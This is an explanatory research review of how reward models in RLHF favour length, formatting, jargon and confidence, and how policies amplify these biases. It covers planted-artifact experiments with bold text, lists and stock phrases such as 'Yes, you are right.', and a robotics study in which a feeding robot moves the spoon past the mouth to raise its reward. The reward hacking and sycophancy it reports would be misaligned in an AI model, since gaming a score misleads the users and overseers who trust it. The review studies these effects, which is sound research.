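A ranking like this would encourage a policy to hedge when it is unsure. Suppose a hedge lowers the score by *a* when the answer is right and raises it by *b* when the answer is wrong, and the policy is right with probability *p*. Hedging then raises the expected score if (1 − *p*) · *b* > *p* · *a*, or *p* < *b* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, the policy should hedge whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. If the reward model scores plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, *b* is negative, and hedging lowers the expected score whatever the value of *p*.

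All five reward models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones significantly more often than not. The hedge also lowered the scores of correct answers more than the ranking allows. When Fein and colleagues added it to the correct answer and left the wrong one plain, the models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

This is the strongest evidence of a penalty on expressed uncertainty, because the two answers to each question differ only in the hedge. But it covers only one phrase, in short answers to questions that have a right answer, so it doesn't show how reward models score an informative qualification or caution in open-ended advice.

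Numerical confidence ratings give a similar result. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to answers from RewardBench, a standard test set of chosen and rejected answers. The prompt explained that the scale ran from 0 to 10. Reward models consistently favoured the higher number between two copies of an answer that differed only in this rating, for both chosen and rejected answers. They also picked the worse answer much more often when it had a high number and the better answer had a low one.

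Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets seldom contain numerical confidence ratings, so the reward models had probably learned to favour confidence from other wording and applied that preference to the ratings. Leng and colleagues also found that models rated their own confidence higher after PPO or DPO training than before.

Fein and colleagues refined the test by checking whether the confidence rating a reward model scored highest (low, medium or high) depended on how well it could judge the question. Ideally, it would score "high" above the others only where it could identify the correct answer. The correlation ranged from 0.001 for the OpenAssistant model to 0.350 for the best recent model, so some recent models do more than reward confidence indiscriminately.

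*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared how two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, scored confident and less confident answers, and found opposite results. ArmoRM rewarded the confident version, with an effect size of +2.40, and Skywork penalised it, at −2.08. The effect size is the average difference in score divided by the spread, and values this large would normally indicate a very strong effect. But the test used only two pairs of answers, and Nadaf warns that effect sizes from such small samples are unstable.

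Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the Skywork result. Nadaf found one direction in the model's internal representation for confident wording and another for hedged wording, then pushed the representation along each. The push towards confident wording raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and the push towards hedged wording raised it by 0.71. If Skywork really penalised confidence, the first push should have lowered the score. The ArmoRM result is more credible because Leng and colleagues tested the same model and also found that it favoured confidence. A newer Skywork model was among the five that penalised hedging in tests by Fein and colleagues.

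### How hedging could still grow in training

Labelers can dislike expressions of doubt in general and still produce labels that teach some kinds of caution. Their instructions may cause this, as OpenAI suspected with InstructGPT. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for judging honesty on a scale of 1 to 5. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, an unconfident wrong answer gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. A judge who followed this prompt would rate caution above a confident mistake. Neither this paper nor the InstructGPT paper measures how much hedging such instructions produce.

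Labelers might also value caution without being told to, but what people say they value is a poor guide to the wording they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated for PRISM. Participants had first rated how important seven qualities were to them, and safety averaged 80.5 out of 100. Those who gave a quality higher priority favoured answers from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a text-based measure of it. Someone who says that safety matters may favour models that others see as safe without rewarding phrases like "please consult a professional".

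Some datasets ask labelers which of two answers is less harmful, and a refusal can easily win that comparison. A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels might then reward cautious wording even where there is no danger. The combined figures from Zhou and colleagues could hide a difference between the two kinds of label, because one of their four datasets was Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

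The evidence for this route is mostly anecdotal. When Hosking and colleagues asked for a sloe gin recipe, a model without RLHF gave one. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, responded that making the drink could be tricky and perhaps illegal, and advised against trying it without proper knowledge. But Llama 2 also had a standing instruction to give safe answers, which may explain the warning. People also rated Llama 2's answers as more assertive than other models' answers of similar quality, so training can evidently make a model refuse more without making its answers sound less confident.

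Hedging could also increase as a side effect of rewarding length, because hedged answers are sometimes longer. The pumpkin answer listed factors and possible outcomes, and a labeler might have liked how thorough it seemed rather than its hedging. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the cautious answers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues were shorter, which is evidence against it as a general rule.

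The best evidence that hedging can help an answer's rating concerns grading for errors. A vague answer makes few claims that could be false, and "there appears to be a dog" is harder to fault than "there is a dog". The benefit depends on who is checking. In the Hosking experiment, the researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers, but the crowdworkers reported more, apparently because they took an unsure tone as a sign of error.

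Model judges may be more lenient. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 answers to questions about images and added hedges such as "appears to be" and stock openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image", without changing the underlying claims. Three recent model judges, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all gave the altered answers higher scores, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on averages of 2.1 to 2.4. Each judge also flagged one to three fewer of the 96 answers for describing things that weren't in the image.

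In a larger dataset with labels from model judges, preferred answers had 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected ones. After DPO training on those labels, a model used 2.3 times as many hedges as before. The experiment with altered answers is good evidence that the added wording raised the judges' scores, but Liang and colleagues added the hedges and the stock openings together, so either could have caused the increase. The judges were models checking answers against images, and crowdworkers comparing ordinary chat answers may react differently.

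## How does a bias in the labels reach the trained model?

A bias in the labels passes first into the reward model and then into the policy, and a mild bias can grow stronger at both stages.

In the WebGPT data, for example, people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. A reward model that learned only this tendency would fit the labels best by scoring the longer answer in each pair about 0.23 points higher, because σ(0.23) is 0.557. Although this margin is small, a policy could raise its average score by writing longer answers to every prompt, including those where people wanted a short one.

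### What reward models learn from the labels

Singhal and colleagues studied the first stage by following reward models through training on their three datasets. They made five passes through the data and, after each pass except the first, recorded how confidently the model agreed with each label:

confidence = r(chosen) − r(rejected).

A large positive value means that the model rates the chosen answer much higher than the rejected one, and a large negative value means the reverse. A value near zero means that it rates them about equally. The researchers averaged the values for each pair, grouped pairs with similar averages, and counted how often the chosen answer in each group was the longer one.

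The models' confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so they learned little from most of the data. On the rest, confidence closely followed length. The models usually favoured the longer answer, both when they confidently agreed with the label and when they confidently disagreed with it.

The overwhelming majority of the models' confident mistakes came from favouring the longer answer. If the models had mainly learned to recognise quality, and length only happened to accompany it, these mistakes should have had many different causes.

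Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer won, has an outsized influence on training. This probably doesn't fully explain the length bias, because when they trained new reward models on only the low-confidence pairs, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Length may also be the most consistent clue to which answer won. A small reward model often can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so what it learns about content from one pair may not help with the next, while a preference for length helps slightly across the whole dataset.

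The table compares the labels with the finished reward models. Singhal and colleagues got the correlations by generating eight answers to each prompt and comparing the answers' scores with their lengths. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the longer of two answers gets the higher score, assuming scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed.

| Dataset | Labels favour the longer answer | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Correlation of score with length | Reward model favours the longer answer (estimate) |
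|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 76% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 69% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73% |

The labels and the correlations cover different sets of answers, so the comparison is rough, but the reward models seem to favour length more consistently than the labels do. The gap is largest for WebGPT, where the labels favour length least. The WebGPT reward model was also the least accurate, which fits the idea that a model relies on length when it can learn little else. Increasing the base model from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters improved accuracy only slightly.

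A reward model can favour length even when its training labels are balanced. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the RLCD data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation between reward and length was still 0.62. But the labels do matter. A reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness labels had a correlation with length of about −0.3, and a policy trained on its scores did not write longer answers. A short refusal is often the least harmful answer, so these labels do little to teach a reward model to favour length.

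### Tests with one feature changed

These correlations can't show that length itself raised the scores, because the longer answers may also have been better. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models more directly, using the same kind of counterfactual pairs they had shown to people. The pairs exaggerated length, list-style structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness.

The researchers made each pair by having a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the exaggerated version to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any other changes the model tends to make when rewriting would appear in both.

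They tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and three model judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Overall, the models chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time. The rate was 60.1% for padding and 89.5% for lists. On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. The model judges chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

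Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but that comparison ignores the opposite signs. On these pairs, the reward model showed a preference that people, on average, did not share, rather than exaggerating one they had.

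Jargon is an example of how this can happen. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, when only one answer contained jargon, labelers chose that answer 54.4% of the time. But people liked jargon less in the counterfactual pairs than this figure would suggest. In ordinary answers, technical terms may accompany expert knowledge, and a reward model can't easily separate their effects on the label, so it may reward the terms even when the knowledge is absent.

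These measures may somewhat overstate how much reward models disagree with people. They record which answer scored higher, not by how much, so a reward model with a slight but consistent preference looks as biased as one with a strong preference. The rewrites also change more than the intended feature. In the printed example for length, the padded answer about exercise also mentions jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day, which a reader might find useful.

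Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for formatting. They gave six open models the same test that GPT-4 Turbo took, which was to choose between an answer and an otherwise identical copy without its bold text or list. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted version. A neutral model would prefer it 50% of the time.

| Model | Bold text | List |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% |
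| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% |

All but one of the models strongly favoured bold text, while their preferences for lists varied more. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately before combining them, was neutral towards lists but not bold text.

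The differences between models partly reflect their training data. FsfairX was trained on a large mixture of preference datasets in which preferred answers had more bold text and lists. Zephyr is a DPO model, and Zhang and colleagues used its implicit reward as its score. It was trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels have less format bias. The models also differ in design, so this comparison alone can't show that the labels caused the differences. Experiments that deliberately plant a bias in the labels give stronger evidence.

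### From the reward model to the policy

If a reward model favours length, the highest-scoring answers to a prompt will tend to be longer, so the policy learns to write longer answers. This is easier than becoming more accurate, because the policy can already write at length but has to produce better answers before the reward model can reward them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, similarly argue that policies amplify surface features because these are easier to produce than better reasoning.

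In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, PPO increased the average length of WebGPT answers from 100 to 230 tokens. In one example, the model was asked why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, it answered in a single sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards, it wrote a long paragraph that added safety concerns, medical conditions and the possibility that some people choose to stay still.

A longer answer might score better because of its length or because training also improved it in other ways. To separate these effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and calculated how much the average score rose within each group. They called the average of these rises, weighted by the number of answers in each group, the non-length gain. Dividing it by the total rise in score gives the share of the improvement that a shift towards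 longer answers can't explain.

As a simplified example, suppose answers are either short or long. Before training, 80 short answers average 0 points and 20 long ones average 1, so the overall average is 0.2. After training, 20 short answers average 0.1 and 80 long ones average 1.1, so the overall average is 0.9. The overall average rises by 0.7, but the average within each group rises by only 0.1. About 14% of the improvement is therefore a non-length gain, and the rest comes from writing more long answers.

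The table gives the results of the standard PPO runs.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the total | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all the improvement in score came from writing longer answers. This was also the dataset where the reward model's confidence followed length most closely, so the bias seems to have passed from the reward model to the trained model.

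The results for Stack look better, but the answers had little room to grow, so the policy's score had to rise in other ways. The answers were already long before training, and afterwards they averaged about the maximum length the experiment allowed.

Comparing answers within length groups is less reliable on WebGPT and Stack, where few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on runs with a stronger KL penalty, and length still explained most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

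More importantly, splitting a gain into length and non-length parts does not separate exploitation from better quality. In another printed example, the model has to say which mixture a magnet can separate. Before training, it chose paper and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, but added a long explanation with some doubtful physics. Much of any rise in score would count as a gain from length, even though the answer became correct. If a policy learned to raise its score by using more bold text without writing more, that rise would count as a non-length gain.

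DPO trains without a separate reward model, but it also made outputs longer. Average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Formatting can grow in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. The reward model was close to neutral in their counterfactual test, choosing bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51% of the time. They then used it to rank a Llama 3 model's own answers and trained the Llama model with DPO on the best and worst of them. After this training, the Llama model used bold text and lists more often. Perhaps its better answers also tended to have more formatting, in which case training on the rankings of even a fairly neutral reward model would increase its formatting.

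### A reward for length alone

If length explains so much of the gain, a policy trained only to write longer answers might do almost as well as one trained on a real reward model. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model's score with

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly the target length gets 1 point, and one that is half as long, or half as long again, gets 0.5. The formula takes no account of what the answer says. The rest of the training, including the KL penalty, stayed the same.

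The researchers compared the policies using AlpacaFarm, which uses OpenAI models in place of human judges. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat those of the original model on 500 new prompts per dataset. The last row involves no further training and takes the longest of eight answers from the original model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO with a reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
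| Length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward almost exactly matched ordinary PPO in simulated preference. The differences were one or two percentage points, well within what chance could produce with 500 prompts. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward also gave answers about half as long, at 118 tokens compared with 230 for ordinary PPO.

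These results don't show that the two kinds of training produce equally good answers. The judges were models, which often favour longer answers, and Singhal and colleagues warn that this may have affected the results. They also didn't report a direct comparison between the two trained policies, which could differ in accuracy or usefulness even if both beat the original model equally often.

The judges can't have judged by length alone, however. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer on average than the answers from the length-only policy but won less often. Training for length must have changed the answers in some other way that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped. A policy could reach its target length by repeating itself, but such text would be unlikely under the reference policy, so the penalty would be high. Adding descriptive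 detail would incur a smaller penalty. Win rates on WebGPT and RLCD were lower without the penalty, which fits this explanation, although the researchers did not test it directly.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Singhal and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter Llama models from 2023, and most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested are from 2024. Developers have since curated their preference data to reduce length bias, with mixed results.

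In tests by Fein and colleagues, four recent reward models no longer favoured long answers to maths questions and sometimes overcorrected by penalising them. Their scores also had little correlation with length in ordinary chat. The team generated 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, and the average correlation among answers to the same prompt ranged from −0.06 to +0.13. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. Much of this difference may come from the choice of prompts and answers, because the older OpenAssistant reward model had a correlation of only 0.17 in Fein and colleagues' chat test.

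When Fein and colleagues pooled the answers to different prompts in another benchmark, RewardBench 2, the recent models' correlations were higher, at 0.27 to 0.47. Pooling mixes the effect of length with differences between prompts, since some prompts call for longer answers. The correlation among answers to a single prompt matters more for training, because methods such as GRPO and best-of-n compare those answers with each other.

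Other tests suggest that style still has a strong influence. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with the voter in only 20% to 51% of these pairs. This doesn't prove that the models are biased, because the test includes only votes that went against length and formatting. Some of those votes may reflect unusual tastes or careless reading, and even a model that predicted the typical voter well would get many of them wrong.

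RM-Bench avoids this problem by using pairs in which one answer is known to be better. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the benchmark includes each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. In the hard pairs, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style and could not judge content would choose correctly half the time, so a score below 50% on these pairs suggests that style is misleading the model.

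Liu and colleagues tested five reward models, which averaged 26% on the hard chat pairs, 32% on code and 41% on maths, but 85% on safety. Four of the models date from 2024. The fifth, a small model from the 2025 Skywork V2 series, scored 32% on chat. Three models of other sizes from the same series were among those that penalised long maths answers in tests by Fein and colleagues. These results are compatible because a model could penalise long maths solutions and still favour elaborate chat answers. The hard pairs differ in formatting as well as length, so formatting may account for some of the low scores.

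*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists artifacts besides length and formatting that remain in current reward models, including a preference for redundant whitespace and invented supporting details.

Policies can still learn to write longer answers. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO on scores from RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model that had agreed with Arena voters least often. They had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the policies' answers for quality and unnecessary verbosity.

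| | Average words | Verbosity | Quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 274 | 0.53 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 331 | 0.74 | 4.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 301 | 0.66 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B after training | 318 | 0.70 | 4.02 |

Qwen's answers became 21% longer and more verbose, with almost no improvement in quality. Llama's answers grew by 6% and improved slightly more than Qwen's. Both increases are far smaller than the 130% rise on WebGPT, but these policies already wrote long answers before training. RM-Mistral-7B also dates from 2024, so the runs don't show how much a policy would gain from writing longer answers under the newest reward models.

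## How do researchers plant an artifact and reverse it at test time?

To find out whether biased labels cause a biased reward model, researchers can create the bias themselves. They tie an artifact to the preferred answers in the training data, train a reward model, and test it on pairs where the artifact no longer goes with the better answer.

### The design, step by step

1. Choose a feature that a program can add, remove or detect, such as bullet points or a stock opening phrase.
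2. Tie the feature to the labels at a known strength. With a 90% tie, for example, each training pair has one bulleted answer and one plain one, and the bulleted answer is the preferred one in 90% of pairs.
3. Train a reward model on these pairs in the usual way, and train another on data without the tie for comparison.
4. Test both on new pairs in which the tie is intact, absent or reversed. A test set with the tie reversed is a flipped test.

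A reward model that rewards only bullets would pick the better answer in 90% of pairs when the planted link between bullets and quality is intact, 50% when bullets are random and 10% when the link is reversed. A reward model that judged quality perfectly would score 100% on all three tests. Researchers who tested only on data with the original link might mistake the bullet-counting model for a fairly good judge of answers.

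Most reward models probably respond to both quality and formatting. Suppose a model adds 1 point to the better answer's score for quality and 2 points to the score of any answer with bullets.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Scores | Reward model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted | Plain | 3 and 0 | Right |
| Bulleted | Bulleted | 3 and 2 | Right |
| Plain | Plain | 1 and 0 | Right |
| Plain | Bulleted | 1 and 2 | Wrong |

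This reward model is wrong only when the worse answer has bullets and the better one doesn't. If every test pair has exactly one bulleted answer, it scores 90%, 50% and 10%, the same as a model that judges only by bullets and ignores quality. Researchers can tell the two apart by adding pairs in which both answers have bullets or neither does. This model gets all of those right, while the one that ignores quality can only guess.

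Training would give bullets more weight than quality in this example, even though quality predicts every label and bullets predict only 90% of them. This is because a reward model has to estimate quality from the text, and its estimate is often wrong. If two clues err independently, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when each clue has a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often it points to the preferred answer. Bullets, at 90%, get a weight of 2.2, while an estimate of quality that is right 73% of the time gets a weight of 1.0. The reward model that best fits the training data will therefore score the bulleted answer higher whenever the two clues disagree.

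Accuracy can also hide a smaller bias. If quality adds 2 points and bullets add 1, the reward model chooses the better answer in every pair, even on the flipped test. But a policy could still gain a point by adding bullets to any plain answer. Some researchers therefore also train a policy on the biased reward model and count how often the artifact appears in its answers.

### Planting lists and bold text

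Zhang and colleagues planted a preference for bold text and lists. They removed every example containing either from the UltraFeedback data, then added a small number of new pairs. In each new pair, the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They then tested how often the reward model chose the formatted version of otherwise identical answers.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
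|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

With 0.7% list-biased data, the preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of bold-biased data raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed formatted answers, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most. Each result comes from 200 test pairs, so a difference of a few points, such as 57.5% against 61%, could be due to chance.

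Although these percentages are small, the formatted answer won in every training pair that differed in formatting, because the rest of the data had no bold text or lists. The answers in those pairs were otherwise identical, so the reward model could lower its loss on them only by favouring the formatting. In ordinary preference data, the formatted answer often loses, so a few hundred planted pairs would probably have less effect.

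Random labelling errors do much less damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data after swapping some of the labels at random. Halving the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers took swaps in about 16% of pairs for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Zhang and colleagues used a different measure, but the contrast makes sense because planted pairs all push the scores in the same direction and random errors don't.

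The tests with identical text show that formatting alone can change a reward model's choice, but not that it can outweigh a real difference in quality. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting did outweigh quality for GPT-4, without the researchers planting an artifact first. In one, two answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more rigorous notation. When the researchers added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 preferred it instead. Two selected examples can't show how often this happens.

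### From the planted reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to select a policy's answers or to train on them. They began with best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers and involves no training. When the reward model was biased towards both bold text and lists, increasing n raised the share of selected answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

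For DPO, they had Llama-3-8B-it write five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, then trained it on the answers a reward model scored best and worst for each prompt, with β at 0.1. They did this with one reward model trained without planted pairs and three trained with pairs biased towards lists, bold text or both. Even the reward model without planted pairs increased formatting, but the one biased towards bold text increased bold text more, which is good evidence that the planted pairs changed the policy's behaviour.

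They also compared this offline form of DPO, in which the policy writes all its training answers before training starts, with two online methods. In iterative DPO, the policy trains for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, writing fresh answers at the start of each round. PPO also trains on the policy's current answers. These runs started from a different model, Llama-3-8B-SFT, which used little bold text. They used the reward model biased towards both features. The KL coefficient for PPO started at 0.01.

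The table also includes two public models that other developers trained from the same starting point, using reward models without planted pairs.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| RLHFlow iterative DPO (public model) | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| OpenRLHF PPO (public model) | 7.9% | 57.4% |

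The online methods increased formatting much more than offline DPO did, although all three methods used the same number of prompts. After its first round, the iterative policy used about as much formatting as the offline policy did after training on three times as many prompts. A likely reason is that once a policy starts to use bold text, more of its new answers contain it, so the reward model can favour it more often.

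Formatting increased in all these runs even though each had some form of KL penalty. In iterative DPO, however, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference policy after each round, so the penalty applied only to changes within a round, and the policy could move further from its starting point with each one. The coefficients of 0.1 and 0.01 belong to different algorithms, so we can't tell from them which policy was more tightly constrained.

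The public models make it hard to say how much of the increase came from planting. RLHFlow's policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than either online policy trained on the planted reward model. RLHFlow's reward model was trained on a large mixture of public datasets in which preferred answers had more formatting. Ordinary labels can evidently produce as much bold text as deliberate planting, at least when a policy trains on answers it generates during training.

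Training also raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, from 10.2% to 21.4% with offline DPO, 28.8% with PPO and 33.1% with iterative DPO. The judge was a GPT-4 model, and the adjustment doesn't cover formatting, so some of this gain may come from bold text and lists. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, changed much less, rising from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO and falling to 73.6% with PPO.

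### Planting a stock phrase

A fixed phrase is even easier to plant than formatting. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used "Sure, here is the response:", which adds nothing to an answer. They put it at the start of 80% of the preferred answers in Anthropic's data and 20% of the rejected ones. If they decided separately for each answer, 68% of pairs had the phrase in only one answer, and in 94% of those pairs it was in the preferred one, a stronger link than the 80% figure suggests.

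For the test, the researchers added the phrase to 30% of the preferred answers and 30% of the rejected ones, which removed the link between the phrase and preference instead of reversing it. An ordinary reward model chose the preferred answer 59.2% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the same kind of model without the planted phrase.

When a random 30% of answers contain the phrase, 42% of test pairs have it in only one answer. A reward model that always chose that answer would be right in half of those pairs. If it kept its usual accuracy of 70.6% on the others, it would score about 62% overall. The actual accuracy was slightly lower, which suggests that the model chose the answer with the phrase in nearly every pair where only one answer had it. The model may also have learned less about quality because the phrase predicted so many of the labels.

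Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, planted a phrase in preference data and measured how often the trained policy used it. In each of their prompts, a user asks a question, suggests the correct answer and admits to being unsure. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and the rejected answer in the rest. After training the policy using PPO with an ordinary reward model, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. For 93% of the prompts, all 50 contained the phrase.

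The phrase "Yes, you are right" appeared in 80% of preferred answers and in almost all of the policy's answers after PPO, but PPO may not have caused all of the increase. The policy had already learned to imitate the preferred answers, and it used the phrase by default before PPO. Wang and colleagues don't report how often, so the effect of the reward model is unclear. Agreeing was also correct, because the user in the prompt template always suggests the correct answer. A flipped test would need users who suggest wrong answers, to see whether the policy still agrees with them.

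### Reversing the link between two real qualities

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reversed a tie completely, but between two real qualities. Using UltraFeedback's separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, they defined the true reward as

r = ¼ · truthfulness + ¾ · instruction-following

and labelled the answer with the higher r as preferred. The reward model saw only the text and the labels.

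The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 answer pairs. The sets differed in how strongly the difference in truthfulness between the two answers correlated with the difference in instruction-following, from 0 to 0.9. They then tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on reversed pairs with a correlation of −0.8, in which the more truthful answer was always worse at following instructions.

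| Correlation in training | Accuracy on matching pairs | Accuracy on reversed pairs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 |

As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on reversed pairs but by less than 2 points on matching pairs. A developer who checked only matching pairs would hardly notice the problem.

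The correlation in training accounts for at most 5 points of the gap. The gap was still 4.8 points when the training data had no correlation, probably because reversed pairs are harder to judge. In these pairs, the two qualities favor different answers, which tends to make the answers closer in overall reward.

To see how a correlation causes errors, suppose answer A is 2 points more truthful than answer B, and B is 1 point better at following instructions. If the true reward gives truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following a weight of ¾, B has the higher reward, because ¾ · 1 is more than ¼ · 2. A reward model that weighted the two qualities equally would choose A. The same model would choose correctly if one answer were better on both counts, because any positive weights would then favor that answer.

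Only pairs in which the two qualities conflict can correct the weights, and a positive correlation makes those pairs rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that if the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of conflicting pairs is

½ − arcsin(ρ) / π,

where ρ is the correlation. This gives 50% when ρ is 0, 30% when it is 0.6 and 14% when it is 0.9. In a training set of 15,000 pairs, the number that can teach the reward model how to weigh the qualities falls from 7,500 to about 2,200. More data would therefore help, as long as the correlation isn't perfect.

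The 0.6 row is the most relevant in practice because the natural correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.63. The researchers got these results by training a small network on top of Llama 3's fixed internal representation. Developers usually train the whole reward model, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

### Accurate rewards and bad behaviour in robotics

In the experiments above, researchers chose the test data. A policy can also break a correlation from the training data by producing behaviour that was rare or absent when the reward model was trained. Tien, He and colleagues showed this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022).

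The robots had three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements. They trained a reward model on the labels, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
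|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models were far more accurate on new pairs than typical reward models for chat, yet policies trained on them behaved much worse than policies trained on the true reward. The learned rewards were at fault, because the policies did raise them. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 on that reward, while the policy that actually fed the person scored only 124.

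In most of the feeding robot's training data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it backwards, towards the face, brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward backward movement instead of closeness to the mouth. Backward movement brings the spoon closer only until it reaches the mouth, but the robot could keep raising its score by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in training.

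Tien and colleagues also varied the information available to the reward model. When they removed joint angles and speeds, which were irrelevant to the true reward in the reaching task, the robot improved almost in proportion to the number of features removed. This didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which is relevant to the task. Length can cause the same difficulty in chat, since it is part of the task for some prompts.

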